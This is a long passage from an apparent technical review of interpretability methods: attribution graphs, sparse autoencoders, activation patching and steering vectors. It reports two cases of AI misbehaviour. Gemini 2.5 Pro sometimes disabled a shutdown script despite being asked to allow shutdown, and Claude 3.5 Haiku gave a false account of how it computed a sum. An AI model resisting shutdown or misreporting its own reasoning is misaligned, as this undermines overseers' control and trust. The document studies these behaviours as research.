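A model can also recall a fact through parallel paths instead of a chain. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found two such paths behind the completion "basketball" in a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays. The words "plays" and "sport" made sports in general more likely, while the name made basketball more likely and football less likely. Suppressing one path greatly affected the answer but affected the other path much less.

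### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "calc: 36+59=" using several paths that run at the same time, rather than the method people learn at school. One path works out the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which leads to features for sums that end in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum with different degrees of precision, and one produces a feature for sums near 92. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two kinds of information are enough to determine the answer.

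The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like an entry in an addition table. The network needs such entries because of how a feature computes its value. Before the threshold, the value is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. Suppose a single feature had to detect every pair that adds up to 5. Its values must then satisfy

v(1, 4) + v(2, 3) = v(1, 3) + v(2, 4)

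because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1+4 and 2+3, the left side is above twice the threshold, so at least one value on the right is above the threshold too. The feature would then respond to 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which is 5. The network therefore can't get from the two numbers to a general "sum is 5" feature in one step, but it can do so through a layer of features for particular pairs.

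The interventions mostly fit this account. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "ends in 6", the whole last-digit path weakened, but the estimate of about 92 survived. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers. The 8 is the last digit of 9+9, which would fit the model adding 9 to itself, but suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91 instead of the 92 that 6+6 would predict.

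Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had reached its answer. It described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but nothing in the graph matches this. The model probably learned to explain addition from people, who carry the one, while next-token training rewarded it only for getting sums right. The example shows that a fluent and mathematically correct explanation can be a false account of the computation. It doesn't count against chains of thought in general, because the model gave this explanation after answering. A model that writes out "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" before answering may well use what it wrote.

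### Where attribution graphs fall short

The researchers selected these examples from their successes. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even those results capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method will therefore probably fail when a developer needs to explain a particular answer.

Freezing the attention patterns leaves a large gap in the graph, which shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. In the acronym prompt, the word "National" had almost no measured influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mattered mainly by directing attention to the other words, an effect the graph can't show. Their interventions also freeze attention, so they can't detect this effect either.

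A missing feature is ambiguous evidence about what a model computed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet about a man who grabbed a carrot, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it began the second line. Pushing the model towards "green" changed the rhyme only when done at that position, which is good evidence that the model planned the word there. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

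A graph also applies to one prompt. To find connections that hold more widely, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each feature's output vectors by the input vectors of later features, which gives a weight V for every pair. Many of the largest weights made no sense. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features that never occur in the same text can still have a large weight between them. The team therefore adjusted each weight by how often the features are active together:

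V′ = V · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

where E is the average over many texts. This brought out more sensible connections, though some of the top ones now had tiny original weights and ranked high mainly because the features tend to occur together.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability start-up Goodfire, tried the method on a task whose mechanism was already partly known. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small, a small older model, should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues had found neurons that together suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features and found many that were active just before larger numbers in a sequence. When measured one at a time, however, the most influential of these promoted large numbers almost regardless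 of the starting year. For example, it could promote 62 when the starting year was 1790, even though 1762 is earlier. Another feature worked only for starting years from 06 to 14.

Goodfire doesn't know the reason. The features may do the comparison only in combination, or the transcoder may divide the computation differently from the network. The team also chose its features from a single graph, for the year 1711, so some may matter mainly for nearby years. Whatever the reason, a graph full of interpretable features can differ from the mechanism other researchers found in the same model.

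### Google DeepMind's disappointment with sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and concluded that it had been measuring the wrong thing. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recall that the team kept reducing the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity without knowing how small the error had to be or what reducing it further would make possible.

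Practical tests were more informative. Contrary to the team's prediction, a probe built from a few interpretable features mostly did no better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe. Results on unlearning were also poor. When Anthropic's researchers tried to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than simple steering vectors.

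Nanda and colleagues gave this research lower priority, but they still consider sparse autoencoders powerful for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal or a representation of whether the model knows anything about a person. When researchers already know what they are looking for, training a probe on labelled examples works better. The results are therefore evidence against sparse autoencoders as a general-purpose tool, but much weaker evidence against using them for discovery.

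### Training a network with fewer connections

A developer could instead train a network to be easier to trace. Barez and colleagues count this among the ways to make a model interpretable by design. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all weights were zero. Each neuron had only a few connections, which left far fewer paths to follow.

The team gave these models simple tasks, such as closing quoted text in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, it removed every part the model didn't need. The remaining circuits were often small enough for a person to follow from input to output, with neurons that matched natural concepts. They consisted of the model's own parts rather than parts of a second network.

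A model with sparser weights performs worse than a denser model of the same size. Larger models improve the trade-off between ability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and even small commercial models have billions. The method also explains a specially trained model rather than the one people already use, although the team had early results on linking the two.

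### Are neurons readable after all?

Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues in an October 2026 essay that most of this untangling was unnecessary. The essay's working hypothesis is that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that a network's own neurons are mostly legible.

Much of the argument concerns InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. When researchers first studied it, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, these networks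 should instead have packed the most unrelated concepts together.

Cammarata also withdraws a well-known example. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car detector in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread its output over unrelated dog neurons. They assumed the network was storing the car there for later neurons to use. Cammarata now points out that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published example with the right structure.

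For language models, the evidence comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. The audit counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately.

| What the neuron responds to | Share in Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

The legibility figures of 1.7% and 90%, three years apart, are not directly comparable because they come from different models, tools and standards. Cammarata also says that the share depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what is considered a single job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the labelling tool missed because it used only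 the preceding text.

Much therefore depends on when two jobs count as related. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this spread from one job to a related one recursive generalization. But a person with enough imagination can find a link between almost any two things. Cammarata's better evidence is that researchers can watch such neurons develop during training, since the order of the steps could contradict an explanation made up afterwards. It would also help to run a blind test in which judges try to tell a neuron's real pairs of jobs from random ones.

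Other researchers were less impressed, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's computation, and objects that the essay overstates the field's progress. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture.

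Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because someone could label nearly every neuron in a model and still be unable to explain how thousands of them produce one answer. Similarly, a list of the addition features above would not explain how the model gets to 95. Cammarata accepts that the importance of combinations of neurons is an open question, and plans to publish technical results on modern language models.

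If the hypothesis holds, tracing would still become simpler. Ameisen and colleagues note that their later steps also work with ordinary neurons in place of transcoder features, but they preferred transcoders because the resulting circuits were smaller and easier to interpret. With legible neurons, researchers could do without the compute-intensive second network and its reconstruction errors, but they would still have to explain attention and work out how the parts combine.

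### Complete or merely useful understanding

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind have stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told while solving maths problems that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The team could investigate this without examining activations. They read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt stated that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

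That shortcut depends on informative written reasoning, which is becoming less dependable. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey gave this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the team wants to detect misbehaviour from activations. It also investigates why models misbehaved in real incidents, which often requires finding out what influenced a decision.

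Anthropic is still developing the older tools. Its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* included new work on sparse autoencoders. Lindsey says the team's current directions also include basic research on how models think and generalise.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this approach judges interpretability work by whether it beats methods that need fewer resources and never look inside the model, regardless of whether the work produces any understanding. In a comment on the DeepMind team's post, another critic argued that important discoveries rarely come with a plan for their use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have written one for theirs.

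Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it the field needs. They want some researchers to continue with it, but think too many already do it because they enjoy it. Their case is strongest where a simple method can answer the question, as one did with the shutdown script. It is weaker for questions like how a model adds two numbers, where the answer and the model's explanation both looked fine and only tracing showed that the model had not added the way it said it did. Nanda and colleagues recommend attribution graphs as a standard tool for developers who already have trained transcoders.

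## Testing an explanation of the internals by intervention

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about how a model computes an answer. The standard way to test it is activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run with the matching activation from another. Swapping "spider" for "ant" with the J-lens was a narrower version of this that changed only two coordinates.

### Patching one activation

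Suppose a researcher claims that one vector in the middle layers tells later layers which animal the spider prompt is about. The test has four steps:

1. Choose two prompts of equal length that differ in one fact and have different answers. Here, the clean prompt asks about the legs of the animal that spins webs (8), and the corrupted prompt asks about the animal that makes honey (6).
2. Run the model on both, record the activations, and measure the logit of "8" minus the logit of "6". Say this logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one.
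3. Run the corrupted prompt again with the chosen activation from the clean run in place of its own. Say the logit difference is now 2.5.
4. Compute how much of the gap between the two prompts the patch closed:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 75%

The model now scores 8 above its original answer to a question about bees. This is more impressive if the researcher replaced only a small part of the model's activations. Patching the whole residual stream at the last position after the last layer would always recover 100%, because the model computes its answer from that vector alone.

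Barez and colleagues point out that the score becomes unstable when the two prompts give similar results. For example, if the clean difference is 0.5, the corrupted difference is 0.4 and the patched difference is 0.7, recovery is 300%. A few such pairs can dominate an average, so it helps to see the raw differences too.

The choice of prompts also limits what the test can find. A part of the network that makes the model answer with a number would show no effect here, because the model uses it for both prompts.

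### Necessary and sufficient parts

Restoring a part in a run that otherwise gives the wrong answer tests whether that part is sufficient, given everything the two prompts share, while removing it from a run that gives the right answer tests whether it is necessary. If two attention heads both carry the information that the animal is a spider, either may be sufficient and neither necessary. A head that carries the word "legs" may be necessary, but patching it into the honey prompt would not change the answer, because both prompts contain that word.

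For a whole circuit, Barez and colleagues define

necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit) / (original performance)

sufficiency = (performance with only the circuit) / (original performance)

If a model answers 80% of questions correctly when intact, 20% without the circuit and 48% with only the circuit, the circuit's necessity is 0.75 and its sufficiency is 0.60. A third score, specificity, is the circuit's effect on the target behaviour divided by its total effect on that behaviour and a set of others. A circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

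### What to put in place of a removed activation

"Removing" a part means replacing its activation with another value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the part's average activation over many prompts, and resampling uses its activation from a different prompt.

The choice can reverse a conclusion. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and selected 12 neurons that seemed to matter for two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing them cut the logit difference between the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for reworded questions and ten new ones.

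But setting the neurons to their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations typically stayed within 0.12 of their average, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing them had removed a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on, and there was no evidence that it had removed any information about Paris.

Resampling gives the component only values it really produces, but it also brings in information from the other prompt. A drop in performance may therefore come from losing the right information or from adding the wrong information. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero and mean ablation as different doses of the same intervention. Two studies that use different ablations can therefore report different effects for the same component without disagreeing about what it does.

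### Backup parts and counterweights

Removing an important part may change the answer very little. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that knocking out one attention layer caused another to increase its effect, partly compensating for the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found this self-repair in models of several families and sizes when they removed single attention heads. The repair was incomplete, varied greatly between prompts and sometimes overcorrected. Part of the repair came from the final rescaling of the residual stream, and part from small sets of neurons.

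Some apparent repair may come from parts that were already active. Suppose a head adds 3 to the right answer's logit, and a later head acts as a counterweight, subtracting 1 in response. Removing the first head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 2. It looks as if a backup had added 1, but nothing new became active. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that such counterweights already oppose the main heads in the intact model. In a well-studied circuit for identifying who received something in a sentence, all seven heads that fitted the paper's account were counterweights.

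Both processes can happen together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier text, one at a time from the small model Pythia-410M. As more heads were removed, backup heads contributed more, while the heads that suppress copying lost almost all their effect.

A small effect from removal is therefore weak evidence that a part does little. Researchers can remove the suspected backups as well, or calculate what the part adds to the logit in the intact run. The second method avoids triggering repair, but it leaves out the part's effects through later layers.

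### Effects that patching creates

Patching can also make an unused part look important. For example, an activation might contain two numbers. The first is 1 for spiders and −1 for bees, but no later layer uses it. Changing the second would change the answer, but it is 0 for both animals.

A researcher now patches only the direction (1, 1), changing the bee activation so that its component along that direction matches the spider activation's. This adds (1, 1) to (−1, 0) and gives (0, 1). The second number is now active and the answer changes, although the model never uses the second number to tell spiders from bees. Patching the whole vector would give (1, 0) and would not change the answer, so it is a useful check on the single-direction result.

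Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this kind of illusion in language models. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe how patching an apparently correct direction changed behaviour as expected, but activating a direction at right angles to it did too. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations still predict and control behaviour. That is a fair defence of using the method for control, but it doesn't support a claim about how the model normally works.

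Lin and Liu want papers to state the assumptions behind such claims. For patching, the assumptions are that the chosen parts cover every causal route, that the patch opens no dormant route, and that the metric captures the property of interest. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on such assumptions. They report the same for another 30 papers, but the coders for those saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely mention such a section.

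### Controls to look for

A reader of an interpretability study should look for five controls:

- Random parts or directions, matched in number and layer, show whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Yavuz's capital-city neurons passed this control, so it needs a companion that matches the content, such as values from similar questions. Quirke's same-operation control did this for the clock-time head.
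- An untrained network shows whether the method finds convincing explanations where there is nothing learned to explain. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a study by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders got similar automatic interpretability scores on random and trained models.
- Held-out prompts should include new facts as well as new wordings. In a second experiment by Yavuz, the effects carried over to rewordings of the same question but were much weaker on other questions.
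- A simpler baseline shows whether the elaborate method was worth using. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, set the task of predicting whether a model that solved an olympiad problem would also solve altered versions. A probe on activations was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence 69%, though with wide margins of error. Guessing would give 50%.
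- Predictions fixed in advance prevent researchers from choosing the prompts, layers or threshold that happen to work. Yavuz wrote down the decision rules before each step and listed every later change.

### What the MIB benchmark found

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark to compare methods for locating mechanisms. One part covers circuits. For each method, the team keeps the highest-scoring connections, patches all others with values from a paired prompt, and computes

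faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is the logit difference and "empty" means that the patch covers everything. A score of 1 means the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. The team repeats this at many circuit sizes and measures the average distance from 1, so 0 is best.

Patching every connection separately is slow. Attribution patching needs only a few runs because it estimates each connection's effect by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient of m. This estimate assumes that m changes linearly with the activation. A refined version, EAP-IG-inputs, averages gradients at several points between the two prompts.

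| Method | Names task, GPT-2 | Names task, Qwen-2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run | 0.28 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes, without intervention | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The last column measures how well each method ranks the connections in a known circuit above the rest, using a network that the team trained to contain that circuit. EAP-IG-inputs did best overall. Exact patching was much less consistent, perhaps because it was so slow that the team used fewer examples. Exact patching also tests connections one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many change together.

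The other part of MIB tests whether researchers can locate a variable from a proposed algorithm, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. If they have found it, replacing it with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The best method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains directions to make such swaps work. When the variable was the position of the right option in easy science questions, DAS produced the predicted answer in 76% of swaps on Gemma 2, averaged over layers. The rate was 63% for swaps of selected raw neurons and 54% for swaps of sparse autoencoder features.

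No method scored above 44% for the carried 1 in Gemma 2, even in its best layer. The methods may have failed, or the model may not carry the 1, as Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently doesn't. DAS also trains a direction to change the output, so it could find a route to the output that is normally inactive, and its score wouldn't show this.

In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report uneven gains from averaging several methods and from dropping connections whose effect changed sign between samples. One entry that dropped these connections scored 0.45 on a Llama multiple-choice task where plain attribution patching scored 0.09. Štefánik and colleagues object that such controlled tasks reveal little about frontier models.

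### More than one valid explanation

More than one explanation may pass these tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect ways to map them onto the network, with at least one for each algorithm.

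XOR has only four input combinations, so there are few inputs on which competing explanations could differ. Networks that learned several logic functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. But larger networks had more, and choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who believes the problem disappears in those models should show why.

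The Goodfire essay on readable neurons describes a *Lion King* riddle that Qwen3-32B answers with "Scar". Removing a particular group of 18 neurons changes the answer to "Simba", an intermediate step in the riddle, while removing 18 random neurons leaves "Scar" at 91%. Yavuz ran similar experiments on three smaller models, replacing the values of 12 neurons with their values from a question about the intermediate step alone. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

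Intervening on four neurons was enough to change Qwen3-1.7B's answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Across the three models, intervening on the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to change it. This was more common when the model was less confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the results. Inserting values from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption.

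Overlapping or interchangeable groups of neurons are less troubling than incompatible algorithms, since the groups may all belong to one larger mechanism. They still matter to anyone who wants to disable a behaviour, because removing one group may leave another that can produce it. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation.

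A stricter standard, causal abstraction, would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states, which should rule out some competing explanations. But *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that this standard only gives a yes-or-no answer, so it can't measure how good a partial explanation is.

### What a proof can guarantee

Explanations based on sparse autoencoders or transcoders can also fail because these networks only approximate the model and may diverge from it on untested prompts. Ladner and Althoff studied this in five small open models. They searched for the largest change in the 20 strongest features that could result from replacing one word of a sentence with a synonym. On average across layers, about 11 of the 20 features remained in GPT-2's autoencoder and about 18 in Gemma 2 2B's.

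These are worst cases that actual sentences may never produce. The search covered a box that contains the activations of the reworded sentences but also many points in between. In the paper's main example, searching inside the box removed the biology features from a request about culturing a sample, but this doesn't show that changing "someone" to "somebody" would remove them. The model's next token also changed for 21% of the one-word rewordings, so some changes in the features may accurately reflect changes in the model.

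The paper's central theorem is that whenever the algorithm confirms an error limit for a box of activations, the limit holds at every point in the box. The error is the largest gap, in any coordinate, between the model's own computation and the approximation. Despite the paper's title, the theorem doesn't show that interpretation is impossible. A related result guarantees that any feature among the 20 strongest stays among them if fewer than 20 others can ever reach its lowest value.

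Exact verification of neural networks is computationally hard in general, so the algorithm uses approximations and may fail to confirm a true limit. The algorithm took about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop. The errors grew in later layers, and direct attacks also found large errors there, so loose approximations can't fully explain the growth.

Retraining GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 6 to keep these errors small reduced the certified limit by about 90% and the number of active features from 74 to 14. Even then, the algorithm could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would remain.

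Each guarantee covers only one layer. To combine them into a proof about the whole model, the box at each layer must contain every output the previous layer could produce, and at layer 6 the boxes were about five times too small. A proof of low error also wouldn't show that the features are labeled correctly or that the dictionary has a feature for every danger. Researchers can still test explanations by intervening on the model itself.

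### Five ways to judge an explanation

Because no single test is enough, Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability methods on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match what happens when researchers intervene? | Correlation between scores and measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the parts account for? | Share of prompts on which changing the parts has a meaningful effect |
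| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across random seeds, settings and paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | Ablation compared with random parts of matched size |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Gain in correct predictions, or in errors fixed |

They want researchers to report all five, including failures, but acknowledge that this may be impractical in large studies and that the thresholds for success are partly arbitrary. Researchers must also choose the replacement value for the necessity score. Yavuz's capital-city neurons would have a clear effect under zero ablation and almost none under resampling, so the score means little unless the study reports which method it used.

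## Changing behaviour through activations or inserted reasoning

Researchers can change a model's behaviour with the same interventions they use to test explanations of it, such as zeroing or replacing an activation. Zhang and colleagues note that only the purpose differs. Changing behaviour can require less understanding, though. A vector that makes a model flatter its users less is useful even if nobody knows why it works, provided it also works on new prompts and doesn't damage anything else.

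### Making a steering vector

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) used the same procedure. For sycophancy, software generates five instructions that call for the trait, five that call for its opposite, and 20 questions. The model answers each question ten times under each instruction, which gives 1,000 answers for each set of instructions. A judge model then discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour.

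The researcher records the activations at one layer, averages them over each set of answers and subtracts:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Topics and phrasing that are common to both sets largely cancel out, so the difference should mostly reflect the trait. During later runs, software adds the vector at every token position with a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Finding a good layer and strength for a steering vector takes trial and error. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried 14 strengths, picked the one that worked best on half of their test instructions, and scored it on the other half. Researchers also need to measure fluency and general ability, because a vector could eliminate flattery by making every answer incoherent.

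### Adding a direction or projecting it out

As a three-dimensional example, suppose two sycophantic answers have the activations (5, 0, 5) and (3, 2, 5), and two frank answers have (0, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0). The averages are (4, 1, 5) and (1, 1, 1), and their difference is (3, 0, 4). Dividing this difference by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0, 0.8).

A new activation h = (2, 3, 1) contains h·v = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 units of v. Adding 5v gives (5, 3, 5), which contains 7 units and should make the answer more sycophantic. To make the answer less sycophantic, a developer can subtract a fixed multiple of v or project out the activation's entire component along v, as amnesic probing does.

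| Activation at one token | Units of v | After subtracting 2v | After projecting v out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 1) | 2 | (0.8, 3, −0.6), 0 units | (0.8, 3, −0.6), 0 units |
| (6, 1, 8) | 10 | (4.8, 1, 6.4), 8 units | (0, 1, 0), 0 units |
| (4, 2, −3) | 0 | (2.8, 2, −4.6), −2 units | (4, 2, −3), 0 units |

Subtraction removes too little at the second token and changes the third unnecessarily. Projection adapts to each token, but it can only remove a trait, and it also removes anything else the model represents along that direction. Zero is also not necessarily a neutral value, as Yavuz's capital-city neurons showed.

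A developer can also clamp a direction, which means setting it to the same value at every token. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, clamp one sparse autoencoder feature by changing its strength from z to α. They keep the autoencoder's reconstruction error, so the activation changes by exactly (α − z) times the feature's direction.

Because projection is a fixed linear operation, an engineer can also build it into the matrices that write to the residual stream. This edits the weights, so the projection applies to every prompt.

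### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

To compare steering with simpler methods, Wu and colleagues tried to make two Gemma 2 models include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their answers to ordinary requests. They used 500 concepts for each layer they tested. A judge model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3/(1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5, and any rating of zero makes the overall score zero.

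They also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in existing text. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. Two of the methods in the table, LoRA and LoReFT, use fine-tuning. LoRA trains small matrices added to the weights, and LoReFT trains an edit to the activations.

| Method | Detecting the concept (0–1) | Producing the concept (0–2) |
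|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe detected concepts almost as well as the best method but was nearly useless for steering. We would expect this if the model makes little use of the direction the probe reads.

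The poor result for sparse autoencoders is partly due to how their features were labelled. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatic descriptions of features, which tend to focus on single words. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, and chose a strength for each feature separately. These features steered nearly as well as LoRA but still not as well as prompting. However, they were only the 50 best matches, chosen after filtering for features likely to affect the output. Some features therefore steer well, but a developer may not find one for the concept they need.

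Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that the comparison can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That training may explain why prompting performs better, but most people who want to change a model's behaviour use models trained this way, so prompting is still the method that others need to outperform.

### Different strengths for different tokens

A steering prompt changes activations too, and Heyman and Vandeputte measured how. They ran the same answer through a model with and without the prompt and subtracted the activations token by token. The prompt had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally at all of them. They therefore trained a replacement that varies its strength:

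h′ = h + α · λ(h) · z, with λ(h) = ReLU(w·h + b)

Here z is the steering direction, and the gate λ uses the activation at each token to compute how strongly to steer there. For example, the method adds 3αz at the start of an opinion if the gate gives 3 there, and nothing at a comma if the gate gives 0. In the method's main form, training adjusts z, w and b so that the steered activations match those the prompt produces.

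On Llama-3.1-8B, at the same level of coherence, a single-layer difference-in-means vector scored 30.2 for producing three character traits, and prompting scored 95.7. Training a constant vector to imitate the prompt raised the single-layer score to 50.1, and adding the gate, which varies the steering strength by token, raised it to 74.7. Steering at every layer scored 91.3 without the gate and 96.4 with it, so most of the improvement over the difference-in-means vector was possible without the gate.

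The version with a gate at every layer also beat prompting on *AxBench* at the layer tested, scoring 1.120 against 1.075 on the larger Gemma model and 0.871 against 0.731 on the smaller one. On the smaller model, however, its answers were less relevant.

Steering was less successful at formatting instructions. Some of them contain a number, such as "Include two sections", and a single direction for "sections" can't specify how many. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting got 85.7% of the formatting instructions right, compared with 71.9% for the best steering method. Using both gave 93.1%, so steering can still be worth adding to a prompt.

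### Side effects at high strength

*AxBench* measures few side effects, so a method can score highest on it while damaging abilities it doesn't test. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and added tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. Any activation steering method that produced a concept more strongly than prompting also had larger side effects overall.

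Heyman and Vandeputte's method had the clearest trade-off. On the larger model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points but caused an average loss of 0.12 across eleven measures, each rescaled to its own range. That average weights every measure equally, but the methods ranked differently on different measures, so a developer who cares mainly about mathematics might prefer a different method than a developer who cares about bias.

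Side effects generally grew with the strength of the vector. In *AxBench*, answers became less relevant to the request as the vectors got larger, and at earlier layers even the concept score fell after a certain point. A very weak vector sometimes improved an unrelated ability. Yang and colleagues found that reversing the vector's direction removed or reversed this gain, which suggests that the vector had also affected a related concept rather than just adding noise.

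Steering can also transfer badly to other languages. Yang's team tested the smaller model in English and then in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. A difference-in-means vector raised the concept score by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages, but the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the others, and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. With prompting, the loss of relevance grew only from 0.11 to 0.20, and fluency hardly changed. Measuring only the concept score would miss most of this damage.

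Steering lets a developer adjust the strength of its effect continuously, which is hard to do with a prompt. Difference in means, a steering method, also needs few examples, while several stronger methods need many more.

### Persona vectors during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on flawed examples can teach it a bad trait along with the intended skill. Chen and colleagues proposed preventing this by adding the trait's vector, v, during training and leaving it out afterwards, which they call preventative steering. Suppose sycophantic examples would train the model to raise the amount of v at some token from 2 units to 7. If the training code already adds 5v, the model can fit those examples without learning to produce the extra 5 units, so training is less likely to change the weights that way. Once the vector is removed, the amount should return to about 2.

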